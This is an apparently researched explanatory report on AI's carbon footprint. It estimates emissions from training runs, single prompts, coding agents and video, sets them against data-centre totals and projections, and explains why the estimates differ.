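**Net effect = emissions from computing + emissions AI's uses add − emissions AI's uses save**

This argument is appealing because a small cut in other emissions could outweigh everything data centres emit. If data centres cause about 0.5% of energy emissions, uses of AI that cut the other 99.5% by 1% would save about twice as much as data centres emit. Masley similarly argues that Google Maps affects emissions far more through how much people drive than through the electricity its servers use.

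The economist Nicholas Stern is the best-known proponent of this view. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways in which AI could help the response to climate change and estimates how much it could cut emissions from power, food and transport. According to LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually*, the cuts could reach 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, more than the increase in emissions from all data centres, including those doing work unrelated to climate. Gore told Borenstein and McDermott that Stern expected AI to cut emissions by 6% to 9% by 2030, five years earlier than the date in the LSE article. Technology companies make similar promises. Caleb Max, who heads an AI industry association, told the same reporters that AI would also solve the energy problems of data centres.

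The estimate by Stern and colleagues assumes that people apply AI effectively in the areas they studied. The savings would offset AI's own emissions only if they would not have happened without AI and if they exceed any emissions that AI's uses add. Small increases in emissions from those uses matter as much as small savings. Sterman and Turliuk find that if AI eventually made the world economy 25% larger, warming in 2100 would rise from 3.3°C to 3.6°C without new climate policy. That extra 0.3°C is about three times the warming from AI's own emissions.

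Repayment also takes time, because a new material or battery has to get from the laboratory to the factory before it saves anything. *A short framing article about energy use and AI, just released* (Koomey, 2026) summarises a chapter that Koomey wrote with the energy researcher Eric Masanet for a report by Microsoft and the utility company Veolia. They think it is impossible to know in advance whether AI will raise or lower energy use in the long run. AI could help grids use more batteries, or it could make oil and gas cheaper to extract. They recommend measuring energy use before and after organisations adopt new AI systems.

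## How much do one training run and one request emit?

Published figures for training a large language model range from about 25 to about 19,000 tonnes of CO2e, and answering a short text prompt emits roughly a tenth of a gram. Coding agents, video and long chains of reasoning can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as that prompt. Most of these figures are estimates rather than meter readings, and one or two wrong assumptions can make an estimate wrong by a factor of ten or more.

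### The architecture-search estimate

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated that Google's architecture search, an automated search for a better model design, emitted 284 tonnes, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, fuel included. They had no access to Google's records, so they began by converting the number of training steps in the published description to GPU hours.

In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), David Patterson and colleagues, including one of the engineers who had run the search, checked the estimate against the original records. Google's chips and data centre were about five times more efficient than the estimate had assumed. The estimate also did not account for the search's use of small stand-in models, so it was too high by a further factor of about 19. Correcting both errors cut the figure by a factor of nearly 90, to 3.2 tonnes.

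Readers made a third mistake by quoting the five-car figure as the emissions from training an ordinary model. The 2019 paper's estimate for BERT, a widely used language model of the time, was well under a tonne. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022) points out that architecture search was already rare for very large models.

An estimate will instead be too low if it leaves out the rest of the server, idle machines or abandoned runs, and an outsider is no more likely to notice this than an overestimate.

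### What developers have published

The table gives training emissions for some well-known models. Most of the figures come from the compilation by Raza and colleagues, and those for Llama 4 come from the information sheet Meta released with the models. "Disclosed" means the developer published an emissions figure, usually calculated from chip-hours. "B" stands for billions of parameters.

| Model | Developer and year | Tonnes CO2e | Basis |
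|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | 552 | Estimated |
| BLOOM | BigScience, 2022 | 25–50 | Disclosed |
| Llama 2 family | Meta, 2023 | 539 | Disclosed |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | 3,100–18,900 | Estimated |
| Llama 3 (8B and 70B) | Meta, 2024 | 2,290 | Disclosed |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | Meta, 2024 | 8,930 | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, 2024 | about 545 | Estimated from disclosed chip-hours |
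| Llama 4 (Scout and Maverick) | Meta, 2025 | 1,999 | Disclosed |

GPT-3 and BLOOM are almost the same size, but training GPT-3 emitted about 22 times as much, on the narrowest count for BLOOM. Most of the gap arises because GPT-3's electricity was 7.5 times as carbon-intensive, and the rest because its training used more energy. Rottenberg and colleagues reproduce figures of 1,287 megawatt-hours (MWh) for GPT-3 and 433 for BLOOM, but these are not quite comparable because only GPT-3's includes the data centre's overhead. Multiplying GPT-3's figure by the grid's carbon intensity gives the full 552 tonnes, so no overhead is missing. With overhead, BLOOM's figure is about 520 MWh. Counting idle machines and the manufacture of the equipment as well doubles BLOOM's emissions from the narrowest count to 50 tonnes.

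Parameter counts are a poor guide to training emissions. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, two-thirds more than the largest Llama 3.1 model, but its estimated training emissions are about a sixteenth as high. It uses only a small part of its network for each word it processes, so training took far fewer operations.

Even disclosed figures can mislead. Raza and colleagues list 539 tonnes for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but Meta's figure covers the whole Llama 2 family, and the 70-billion-parameter model accounts for only 291 tonnes of it. Llama 4's total of 1,999 tonnes is far below Llama 3.1's, but it excludes the training of Behemoth, a much larger unreleased model whose outputs Meta used to help train Maverick.

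The estimates for GPT-4 rest on very little evidence. Rottenberg and colleagues cite the lowest, 3,088 tonnes of emissions from 7,200 MWh of electricity. This works out to 429 g/kWh, the same carbon intensity as in the GPT-3 estimate three years earlier. Raza and colleagues cite other analyses that put the energy use at tens of gigawatt-hours, several times the figure in the lowest estimate.

### A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations

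For the newest commercial models, an outsider usually has to start from the number of arithmetic operations. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> makes a useful example because California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses that number as a threshold. Suppose that each accelerator performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, that it and its share of the server draw 1.4 kW, that the PUE is 1.1, and that the grid emits 350 g/kWh:

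- 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> accelerator-seconds, or 69 million accelerator-hours
- 69 million hours × 1.4 kW × 1.1 = about 107 GWh
- 107 GWh × 350 g/kWh = about 37,000 tonnes

At the 7 tonnes a year of an average Briton, that is the annual footprint of about 5,300 people.

The speed at which the chips run is the least certain technical input. The example assumes about 40% of the peak speed of the H800, the Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as its reference. Epoch AI's range of 15% to 35% for the main phase of training would raise the total to between 43,000 and 100,000 tonnes. Reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model practises tasks and a grading system scores the results, runs at 20% of peak or less because the model spends much of that time generating answers. Newer chips would lower the total because they do more operations per unit of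 energy. A developer on a grid that emits 50 g/kWh would emit about 5,300 tonnes for the same 107 GWh.

Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 provide a check on the method. Meta reported that training the 405-billion-parameter model took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and emitted 8,930 tonnes, which scales to about 23,500 tonnes for 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The example's estimate is higher mainly because it assumes 1,400 watts for the chip and the rest of its server, while Meta counted only the chip's rated 700 watts.

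Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same point on the same day, 4 December. A forum post, backslashN's *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), reports McCandlish's clarification that the number includes the later phases of training. On the example's assumptions, most of these models therefore emitted less than 37,000 tonnes each in their final runs, and some emitted much less.

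The statement led at least one forecaster to revise an estimate within a day. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, had guessed that training one generation of Anthropic's Opus models took the output of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and cut this to about 25,000. Anthropic had also corrected an outside estimate in March 2025. After the writer Ethan Mollick published a figure for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company told him that the model was not a 10<sup>26</sup> model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). If the run cost $30 million, it would have used 10 to 20 million chip-hours at Epoch AI's assumed price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With the power, overhead and grid used above, it would have emitted roughly 5,000 to 11,000 tonnes.

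The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic says it trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs. Nesov notes that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded that amount. The statement also can't be assumed to hold for other companies. According to IT之家, Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data.

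### The runs that the figures leave out

All of these figures are for final runs, the ones that produced a released model. They usually leave out failed runs, experiments, unreleased models and the computing used to generate training data. In Epoch AI's comparison, final runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on research and development computing at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers.

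If energy use were proportional to spending, the full development of a model would use four to ten times as much energy as its final training run, and the 37,000 tonnes in the example would become about 165,000 to 390,000. This is a rough upper range, because chips waiting between experiments draw less power than chips in a long training run, and some of the research will serve later models. Even so, the choice of what to count can affect the estimate more than anything in the calculation above.

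The gap looks wider still at Anthropic. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, more than half of it on R&D. At Epoch AI's prices, the 69 million accelerator-hours of a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run would cost $100 million to $210 million, or at most about 5% of that R&D spending. Anthropic's models may need fewer operations than people assumed, but its spending on computing has grown very fast. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts that spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

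Emissions per training run can fall while total emissions from developing models rise. OpenAI's GPT-5 is probably an example. Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used less computing than its predecessor GPT-4.5's, but that its development as a whole probably used more, because OpenAI's spending on computing for R&D was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

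Small projects can divide their electricity use quite differently between the main training runs and other work. Lakim and colleagues added up the electricity for Noor, a set of Arabic language models with up to 13 billion parameters, including data storage, early experiments and the researchers' laptops. The total was 59 MWh, 30% of which went to uses other than the main training runs. Developers of much larger models rarely publish such a complete count.

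### Mistral's life-cycle study

*Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports total emissions of 20,400 tonnes of CO2e for training the model Mistral Large 2 and 18 months of its use. The study covers training, use and the manufacture of the equipment. The model's French developer, Mistral, carried it out with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's ecological transition agency, ADEME.

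Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion parameters, less than a third as many as the largest Llama 3.1 model, but its reported emissions are more than twice as high. The two totals are a poor guide to how efficiently each company trains, because Meta's leaves out use and hardware manufacture. Mistral did not publish separate figures for training and use. It is also unclear what period Mistral's total covers. The company dates it to January 2025, only six months after the model's release.

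Mistral estimated that generating each additional 400-token answer emits 1.14 grams. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write, and 400 of them fill roughly a page. About 18 billion such answers would emit as much as the entire 20,400-tonne total, which also includes training.

### One text prompt

In a 2025 Google study, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues found a far lower figure for Gemini. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) and emitted 0.03 grams of CO2e. A year earlier, the median prompt used 33 times as much energy and emitted 44 times as much CO2e.

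The study's estimate includes everything in that breakdown, which is more than most earlier work covered. Counting only the active accelerators would have given about 0.10 Wh. The estimate excludes training, the internet connection and the user's own device.

Critics had two main objections to the carbon figure. The first was that Google reported a median, the value that half of all prompts fall below. If 90 of every 100 prompts used 0.24 Wh and the other 10 used 10 Wh, the median would be 0.24 Wh but the average would be about 1.2 Wh, five times as high. Google chose the median because a few very demanding prompts distort the average, which is reasonable for describing a typical prompt. But Google didn't give the average or the number of prompts, which are both needed to calculate total emissions.

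The other objection was to Google's accounting, which credited its clean-power purchases and so put its electricity's emissions at about 94 g/kWh. Alex de Vries-Gao and Shaolei Ren, a researcher at the University of California, Riverside, told The Verge that Google should also have given a figure based on the local grids. At 350 g/kWh, the 0.24 Wh of electricity alone would emit about 0.08 grams, and the total would be roughly three times what Google reported, though still tiny.

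The energy figure is similar to others for ordinary chat. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh, but did not explain how the company had calculated this or what counted as a query. *SEALing the Gap* (Pathania, Mehra and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside estimate of 0.42 Wh for a short prompt to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The three figures agree to within a factor of two, which is unusually close for this subject, though two of them come from companies with an interest in low numbers.

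### Reasoning, coding agents and video

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and each step takes energy. *Energy costs of communicating with AI* (Dauner and Socher, 2025) tested 14 open models on the same 1,000 questions. The reasoning models produced an average of 544 reasoning tokens per question, while models that answered concisely needed 38 tokens. The most polluting model emitted up to 50 times as much as the least polluting. But no model that emitted less than half a gram of CO2 equivalent per question answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

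*How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham et al., 2025) estimates the energy use of closed models from their response times and likely hardware. It estimates that a long prompt to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, uses over 33 Wh, about 80 times the estimate for a short prompt to GPT-4o. Part of that gap comes from the difference in prompt length.

Coding agents multiply the number of steps again. An agent reads files, runs a program, looks at the result and tries something else, and at each step the model has to process much of what came before. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026), the software developer Simon Couch estimated that a median Claude Code session used about 41 Wh. Hausfather's 370 kg a year, from the previous section, is about 1 kg a day, equivalent to 12,000 median Gemini prompts on a 350 g/kWh grid. Each estimate is based on one person's records, and neither Couch nor Hausfather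 had access to Anthropic's meters.

Video needs the most energy per request, because the model generates many frames and has to keep them consistent. MIT Technology Review's *We did the math on AI's energy footprint* (2025) reported that CogVideoX, an open video model, used about 940 Wh (3.4 million joules) to generate five seconds of video. An older version used about 30 Wh for a shorter, lower-quality clip. *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2025) found that energy grew with the square of a video's length and of its resolution, so doubling the length roughly quadrupled the energy.

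The next table converts all of these at 350 g/kWh, leaving out manufacture.

| Request | Energy (Wh) | Grams CO2e | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | 0.08 | Disclosed, with method |
| Average ChatGPT query | 0.34 | 0.12 | Disclosed, without method |
| Short GPT-4o prompt | 0.42 | 0.15 | Estimated |
| Long o3 prompt | 33 | 12 | Estimated |
| Median Claude Code session | 41 | 14 | Estimated |
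| Five-second CogVideoX video | 940 | 330 | Measured on an open model |

The figures date from 2025 and early 2026, and most are for models that are no longer current. The differences between kinds of request will probably hold for longer than the exact figures, because a long task will still take many more operations than a short one.

### Why the figures differ so much

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of nearly 4,000, mostly because the tasks are so different. Even estimates for the same kind of task can differ by more than a factor of ten.

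Much of this comes from how many requests a server processes at once. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A busy service processes many users' requests together, so they share the energy used for each reading, whereas a researcher testing one prompt at a time uses all of it on that prompt. Lakim and colleagues assumed single requests when they estimated that Noor's largest model would use 26 joules per token. A 400-token answer would then take 2.9 Wh, 12 times Google's figure for a median prompt, though Noor was a far smaller and weaker model than Gemini. Applying a laboratory measurement like that to a commercial service gives a very high estimate.

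Ignoring the prompt makes an estimate too low. Pathania and colleagues, who work at the consultancy Accenture, criticize some tools for counting only the tokens a model generates, so that the length of the prompt doesn't affect the estimate. The omission makes little difference for a short question but a large one for a coding agent, which may process a hundred pages to change one line.

The SEAL tool predicts a request's energy use from the length of the prompt and answer, the response time, the size of the model and the type of chip. Its average error was 5% to 7% for models within the range of sizes it was trained on, and 25% to 32% for larger models. Its estimates for two older Llama models were 22% and 17% higher than separate measurements. These errors are small for the field, but users of a closed model have to guess its size and chip, and a guess about size can easily be several times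 too high or too low.

The remaining differences come from what each estimate covers and how it counts emissions. Mistral's 1.14 grams is nearly 40 times Google's 0.03, but Mistral's figure is for a full page of text, while Google's is for its users' median prompt. Google also counted its clean-power purchases as lowering its emissions, and its very large number of users kept its servers busy. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the gap each of these factors explains.

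### Training against inference

Researchers, including Pathania and colleagues, often write that inference soon overtakes training, which is plausible if training means only one model's final run. OpenAI has reported over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh each, they would use 0.85 GWh a day and match the example run's 107 GWh in about four months. Inference can overtake training much faster for a small model. Lakim and colleagues calculated that Noor's largest model would use as much energy as its training after generating only about 3 billion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 was at one point generating 4.5 billion words a day.

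Inference makes up a smaller share of computing spending when "training" includes the research behind it. OpenAI spent some $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, including about $500 million on final training runs. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, it spent another $1.8 billion on inference. That was more than three times the spending on final runs, but only about a quarter of all computing spending. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI gives $4.1 billion for training and an implied $2.7 billion for inference, so inference made up 40% of the total. Inference's share was less than a third in the first half of 2026.

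Facebook's older split of 70% for inference included the recommendation models that choose what users see, which take little computing to train compared with the computing used to run them so many times. A company that sells access to a chatbot while rushing to develop the next one will use a larger share of its computing for research. Shares of spending are only a rough guide to shares of electricity, since the price of an hour on a chip does not depend on how hard the chip is working. But they are the best evidence for the leading developers, and they suggest that even accurate per-request figures would leave out half or more of the computing these companies use.

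## How large are the total emissions, and where are they heading?

Data centres of all kinds emitted roughly 170 to 190 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about 0.5% of the world's emissions from energy. AI probably caused about a third of that. International projections of the total for 2030 range from 300 to 400 million tonnes. Some estimates for the United States alone are as high or higher, mostly because they include gas plants and data centres that companies have announced but may never build.

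### All data centres, worldwide

Companies don't publish enough data to add up AI's emissions request by request, so analysts start from the electricity that data centres use. The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and projects about 950 TWh for 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity. In April 2026 it projected that their emissions would double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which implies roughly 175 million tonnes now. That is about 360 g per kWh, somewhat below the world average of 435 g.

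Other estimates for 2025 are close. A United Nations University report estimates 448 TWh of electricity use and 189 million tonnes of emissions, according to *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (2026). The German research institute Öko-Institut, which used regional electricity mixes, estimated at least 170 million tonnes of CO2e. These figures cover running data centres. If manufacturing made up the same share of lifetime emissions as it does for Google's AI hardware, about a tenth, it would add about 20 million tonnes.

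In its newest projection, from the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the IEA expects data centres' electricity use to double to about 1,000 TWh by 2030 and their CO₂ emissions to rise by 70% (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). A 70% rise from 175 million tonnes would bring emissions to about 300 million.

The IEA bases its projections of electricity use on how many servers manufacturers are likely to ship, how much power the servers draw, how hard they run and how much cooling they need. It also considers possible limits on construction. The five largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects them to spend 75% more in 2026. Yet its projection of electricity use in 2030 has barely changed since 2025, because grid connections, chips and finance are all in short supply. The IEA expects a shortage of the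 fast memory that accelerators need to last until at least the end of 2027.

Emissions also depend on the source of the power. According to Kitson, the IEA expects that by 2030 natural gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for US data centres, coal will supply nearly half for AI data centres in China, and renewables will supply about 70% in the European Union. For emissions to rise by only 70% while electricity use doubles, average emissions per kilowatt-hour have to fall by about 15%.

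That could happen even if American data centres burned more gas. A supply of 60% gas and 40% carbon-free power would average 240 g/kWh if the gas plants emitted 400 g/kWh. The US average was about 370 g/kWh in 2023, when coal supplied part of the power.

The UN University report is less hopeful about the grid. It projects slightly less electricity use in 2030 than the IEA does, but about 100 million tonnes more emissions:

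| Source | Year | Electricity (TWh) | Emissions (million tonnes) | Implied carbon intensity (g/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 2025 | 485 | about 175 | 360 |
| UN University | 2025 | 448 | 189 | 420 |
| IEA | 2030 | about 1,000 | about 300 | 300 |
| UN University | 2030 | 935 | 399 | 430 |

The UN University figures imply that generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity will cause the same emissions in 2030 as in 2025. This accounts for the whole gap between the two projections for 2030, which hardly differ on electricity demand.

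Electricity demand is much less certain after 2030. In its 2025 report, the IEA gave a range of 700 to 1,700 TWh for 2035, with emissions of up to 500 million tonnes in the fastest-growing case. In its April 2026 report, it added that new factories for chips and power equipment, and wider use of energy-intensive kinds of AI, could push demand higher still.

### How much of the total is AI

Most data centres also store files, host websites and run business software, and their operators rarely say how much of the work is AI. The IEA therefore counts AI-focused data centres as a separate group. This only approximates AI's share of the work, because some AI runs in ordinary data centres and AI-focused ones can do other work.

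The IEA's growth rates imply that AI-focused data centres used at most about 210 TWh in 2025, a little over 40% of the total for all data centres. Total use rose by about 70 TWh from 2024, and use by the AI-focused ones rose by 50%, so their use could only have been higher if other data centres' use fell. Hannah Ritchie's comparison, in which 3.65 TWh of chatbot questions made up about 2% of AI-focused data centres' use, implies roughly 180 TWh. At 360 g/kWh, that would mean emissions of 65 million tonnes.

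Alex de Vries-Gao reached a similar result by working instead from the production of AI chips. He estimates emissions of 33 to 80 million tonnes for 2025. The range is wide because, based on the evidence on chips, AI's power demand could be anywhere from about 9 to 23 gigawatts.

*Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI servers in the United States could add 24 to 44 million tonnes of CO2e a year between 2024 and 2030. The projection is based on bottlenecks in chip supply, so it would be too low if manufacturers expanded faster than expected.

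AI's share is rising quickly. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030. That is about 25% a year, half the 2025 growth rate of 50%. If growth stayed at 50%, their use would rise from 180 TWh in 2025 to nearly 1,400 TWh in 2030. Even if other data centres' use did not grow, the total for all data centres in 2030 would be close to 1,700 TWh, the top of the IEA's range for 2035.

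The shortages of chips and power make a slowdown plausible, but some of the IEA's own evidence suggests that growth may stay fast for a while. Its satellite tracking shows that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months. Operators fill new buildings with servers gradually, so much of the electricity use from that construction is still to come. The IEA also reports that the main model providers had three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times the revenue.

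### The Harvard count of 403 data centres

In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) studied "hyperscale" data centres, the largest class, between May 2024 and April 2025. The team, led by researchers at Harvard University, worked from individual buildings instead of national totals. The June 2026 draft describes the method in detail.

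They began with a commercial list of 675 sites and used satellite images and maps of building outlines to confirm 403 of them. The list gave the electrical capacity of 397, and a statistical model filled in the other six from their floor area, climate and grid region. The average was 39.9 megawatts. Multiplying capacity by the hours in a year gives the most electricity a site could use, so the researchers also needed a load factor, the share of that maximum that a site really draws:

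**403 sites × 39.9 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.58 = about 82 TWh**

The load factor of 0.58 is an assumption. Operators build electrical systems for the hottest days and leave room for more servers, so a typical site draws well under its maximum. Guidi and colleagues checked the figure against a separate calculation using local cooling needs, which gave 0.59. They tried factors from 0.48 to 0.70, which gave totals from 68 to 99 TWh.

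The emissions estimate assigns each data centre to its grid region and assumes that it drew on every power plant there in proportion to the plant's annual output. It therefore reflects the local grid's average emissions and leaves out marginal effects and the companies' clean-power contracts.

The version published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026 gives 82 TWh of electricity use, about 1.8% of US consumption, and 25.7 million tonnes of emissions, as Borenstein and McDermott reported. The study covers only some US data centres, and it includes non-AI computing because the researchers could not tell which sites ran AI. Using IEA figures, they estimate that all US data centres used about 200 TWh in 2024. At the published study's carbon intensity, that would mean about 63 million tonnes, or 4% of the 1,485 million tonnes that the US power industry emits (Fortune, 2026).

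Growth in electricity use over seven years can explain why the new study's emissions estimate is two to three times as high as those of earlier studies, so the earlier studies did not necessarily undercount. Sustainability Online's *Electricity consumption of hyperscale data centres rivals that of some US states* (2026) describes the comparison as one with an estimate for 2018, which was 10.5 million tonnes from 22.85 TWh. Electricity use in the new study is 3.6 times as high.

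### Why the Harvard figure fell by half

Earlier drafts of the study reported much higher emissions. An early one, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, put the total at over 52 million tonnes for the same 403 sites and twelve months.

| Version | Electricity (TWh) | Emissions (million tonnes) | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
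| Early draft | 93.7 | over 52 | about 560 |
| June 2026 draft | 81.8 | 44.6 | 545 |
| Published, November 2026 | 82 | 25.7 | 313 |

The June draft explains the first fall in the estimate. The early draft used a load factor of 0.663, which came from research on how hard servers work. This was too high for a whole building's electrical capacity, some of which is spare. Lowering it to 0.58 cut the estimate of electricity use by an eighth. Newer government data on power plants lowered the emissions estimate by about 3%.

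Neither change can explain the second, larger fall, because electricity use stayed the same and so did the share from fossil fuels, at about 54% according to EconoTimes' *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (2026). Only the emissions per kilowatt-hour changed, falling by more than 40%.

The most likely explanation is that the drafts left nuclear and most renewable power out of the average. In the June draft, Guidi and colleagues label their regional carbon intensities "combustion" rates. In US government data, a combustion rate is a region's emissions divided by the output of plants that burn fuel, which excludes reactors, dams, wind and solar. That makes it higher than the average for all electricity on the grid.

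The draft's fuel shares fit this explanation. In PJM, the grid region that includes Virginia, coal supplied 13.8% of the electricity and gas 45.5%. At typical emission rates of 1,000 g/kWh for coal and 400 g/kWh for gas, the average over all electricity is 320 g/kWh. Dividing the same emissions by the output of fossil plants alone, 60% of the total, gives 533 g/kWh, close to the June draft's 535. Nationally, multiplying the draft's 44.6 million tonnes by the 54% fossil share gives 24 million, close to the published 25.7 million.

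The ranking of states also suggests this. Oregon came second to Virginia in the June draft, although much of its power comes from dams. Counting the dams would lower Oregon's emissions more than most states', and Oregon is not among the three states that together make up about half of the published total, which are Virginia, Iowa and Ohio according to Focal News' *Harvard-led study finds largest U.S. data centers emit as much carbon* (2026).

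The drafts also reported that these data centres used electricity about 50% more carbon-intensive than the US average. If the drafts used combustion rates, they compared a figure for fuel-burning plants with an average for all plants. The published totals imply an intensity about 15% below the national average, so the drafts are poor evidence that US data centres run on unusually dirty power.

The lower figure could still understate current emissions, because it covers a period that ended in April 2025 and the government data may omit power plants on data centre sites. Gianluca Guidi, the lead author, told Sustainability Online that electricity use and emissions "could already be substantially larger now in 2026".

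### How a US estimate can exceed a projection for the world

Data centres planned in the United States could add as much as 662 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, according to Nelder. That is almost twice what the IEA projects for all the world's data centres combined in 2035.

Gas plants emitting 400 g/kWh would have to generate about 1,650 TWh a year to emit 662 million tonnes, far more than the 950 TWh that the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. Generating that much would take 189 gigawatts of gas plants, equal to all the proposed capacity in Global Energy Monitor's count, running every hour of the year. Emissions would therefore get this high only if developers built nearly everything they have announced, ran it almost constantly and powered it mainly with fossil fuels.

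Gas plants on a data centre's own site, at least, are unlikely to run constantly at full capacity. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site gas supply needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses, to cover breakdowns and swings in demand. Even if the computers never slowed down, the plants would average 59% to 77% of their capacity, and emissions would fall from 662 million tonnes to between 390 and 510 million.

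Bloomberg estimates that 99 proposed gas plants would raise US power emissions by about a fifth at normal running rates and by as much as a third at full capacity. Tech Newsday's *AI data centre boom drives surge in U.S. gas-powered infrastructure* describes a dispute over emissions permits, which assume maximum operation. Industry representatives say that real emissions are usually lower. Researchers reply that data centres draw power more steadily than other customers, so their plants could come closer to the permitted maximum. Steady demand does raise running hours, but the spare capacity limits how far they can rise.

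Future emissions depend most on how many planned projects developers finish. The IEA's satellite tracking found that only about a fifth of US on-site gas projects had started clearing land or building. If developers finished only those projects, emissions would be roughly 80 to 100 million tonnes instead of 390 to 510 million.

A Financial Times analysis excluded phantom projects by counting only data centres under construction. It found that the 60 largest being built by leading US technology companies would emit 101.5 million tons a year, according to Jalopnik's *Analysis Shows All Those Data Centers Under Construction Will Output As Much*. This is less than a sixth of the 662 million, but it is still hard to reconcile with the IEA's projection, which implies a worldwide increase of about 120 million tonnes by 2030. The 60 sites would account for more than four-fifths of that increase.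 Either the sites will emit less than the analysis assumed, some will open after 2030, or the IEA's figure is too low.

Growth in electricity use could raise US data centre emissions by about as much as a complete switch to fossil fuels. The American Chemical Society's *Data center emissions could be curbed with underground carbon capture* describes a calculation in which US data centres run entirely on fossil fuels and their emissions rise 4.5-fold, from 90 million tons in 2025 to 404 million in 2030. Fossil fuels already supply about half of the power for large data centres, so switching to them completely would roughly double the emissions per kilowatt-hour. Electricity use must therefore also more than double in the calculation.

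| Estimate | What it counts | Million tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| Guidi and colleagues, published version | 403 large data centres, 2024–25 | 25.7 |
| Financial Times, via Jalopnik | 60 largest data centres under construction | 101.5 |
| Bloomberg, via Fortune | 99 proposed gas plants, normal running | 318 |
| American Chemical Society | All US data centres in 2030, fossil power only | 404 |
| Nelder | Planned US data centres, upper estimate | 662 |

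The percentages in these studies need as much care as the totals, because they can be shares of different things. The 662 million tonnes equal 45% of the US power industry's current emissions. *Data Crunch*, by the campaign group the Center for Biological Diversity, projects over 350 million tonnes from US data centres in 2035 and gives an almost identical share, 44%. But that is a share of the emissions that a climate target would allow, about 800 million tonnes, rather than of actual emissions. As a share of the power industry's current emissions, the projection would be about 24%.

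The high estimates are useful for showing what could happen if governments approved every project and developers found the money and turbines to build them. But they are poor forecasts, because counts of announced projects include so many duplicates.

### What would tell the projections apart

The growth in electricity use by AI-focused data centres in 2026 and 2027 will be the clearest early test of the IEA's projection, which has their use tripling between 2025 and 2030, or growing by about 25% a year on average. Another year of growth near 50% would not contradict the projection, since growth could slow later. Two such years would raise their use from 180 TWh in 2025 to about 405 TWh in 2027, and it could then grow by only about 10% a year to stay within the projection for 2030.

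Turbine orders and site work are the best evidence of which planned US gas plants will be built. Every gas plant needs a turbine, and manufacturers have long queues after orders rose by 70% in 2025. Counting only projects with both a turbine on order and work under way on the site would remove most of the duplicates. If these projects stayed near a fifth of announced capacity through 2027, estimates of several hundred million tonnes of emissions in 2030 would look far too high. Satellite images can confirm that a plant exists, but working out how many hours it runs requires data on its fuel use.

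The IEA's and UN University's projections differ because the IEA's require the carbon intensity of the power to fall by about 3% a year, while UN University's leave it flat. A single year's data could mislead, because rainfall and gas prices also affect which power plants run, but three or four years of data should show a trend. If investment slumps, all of these projections could be too high, whatever happens to the grid. The IEA notes that companies can no longer pay for data centres out of their own funds, so growth depends on investors continuing to believe that AI will earn the money back.

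## Which power plants supply AI, and how do companies count their emissions?

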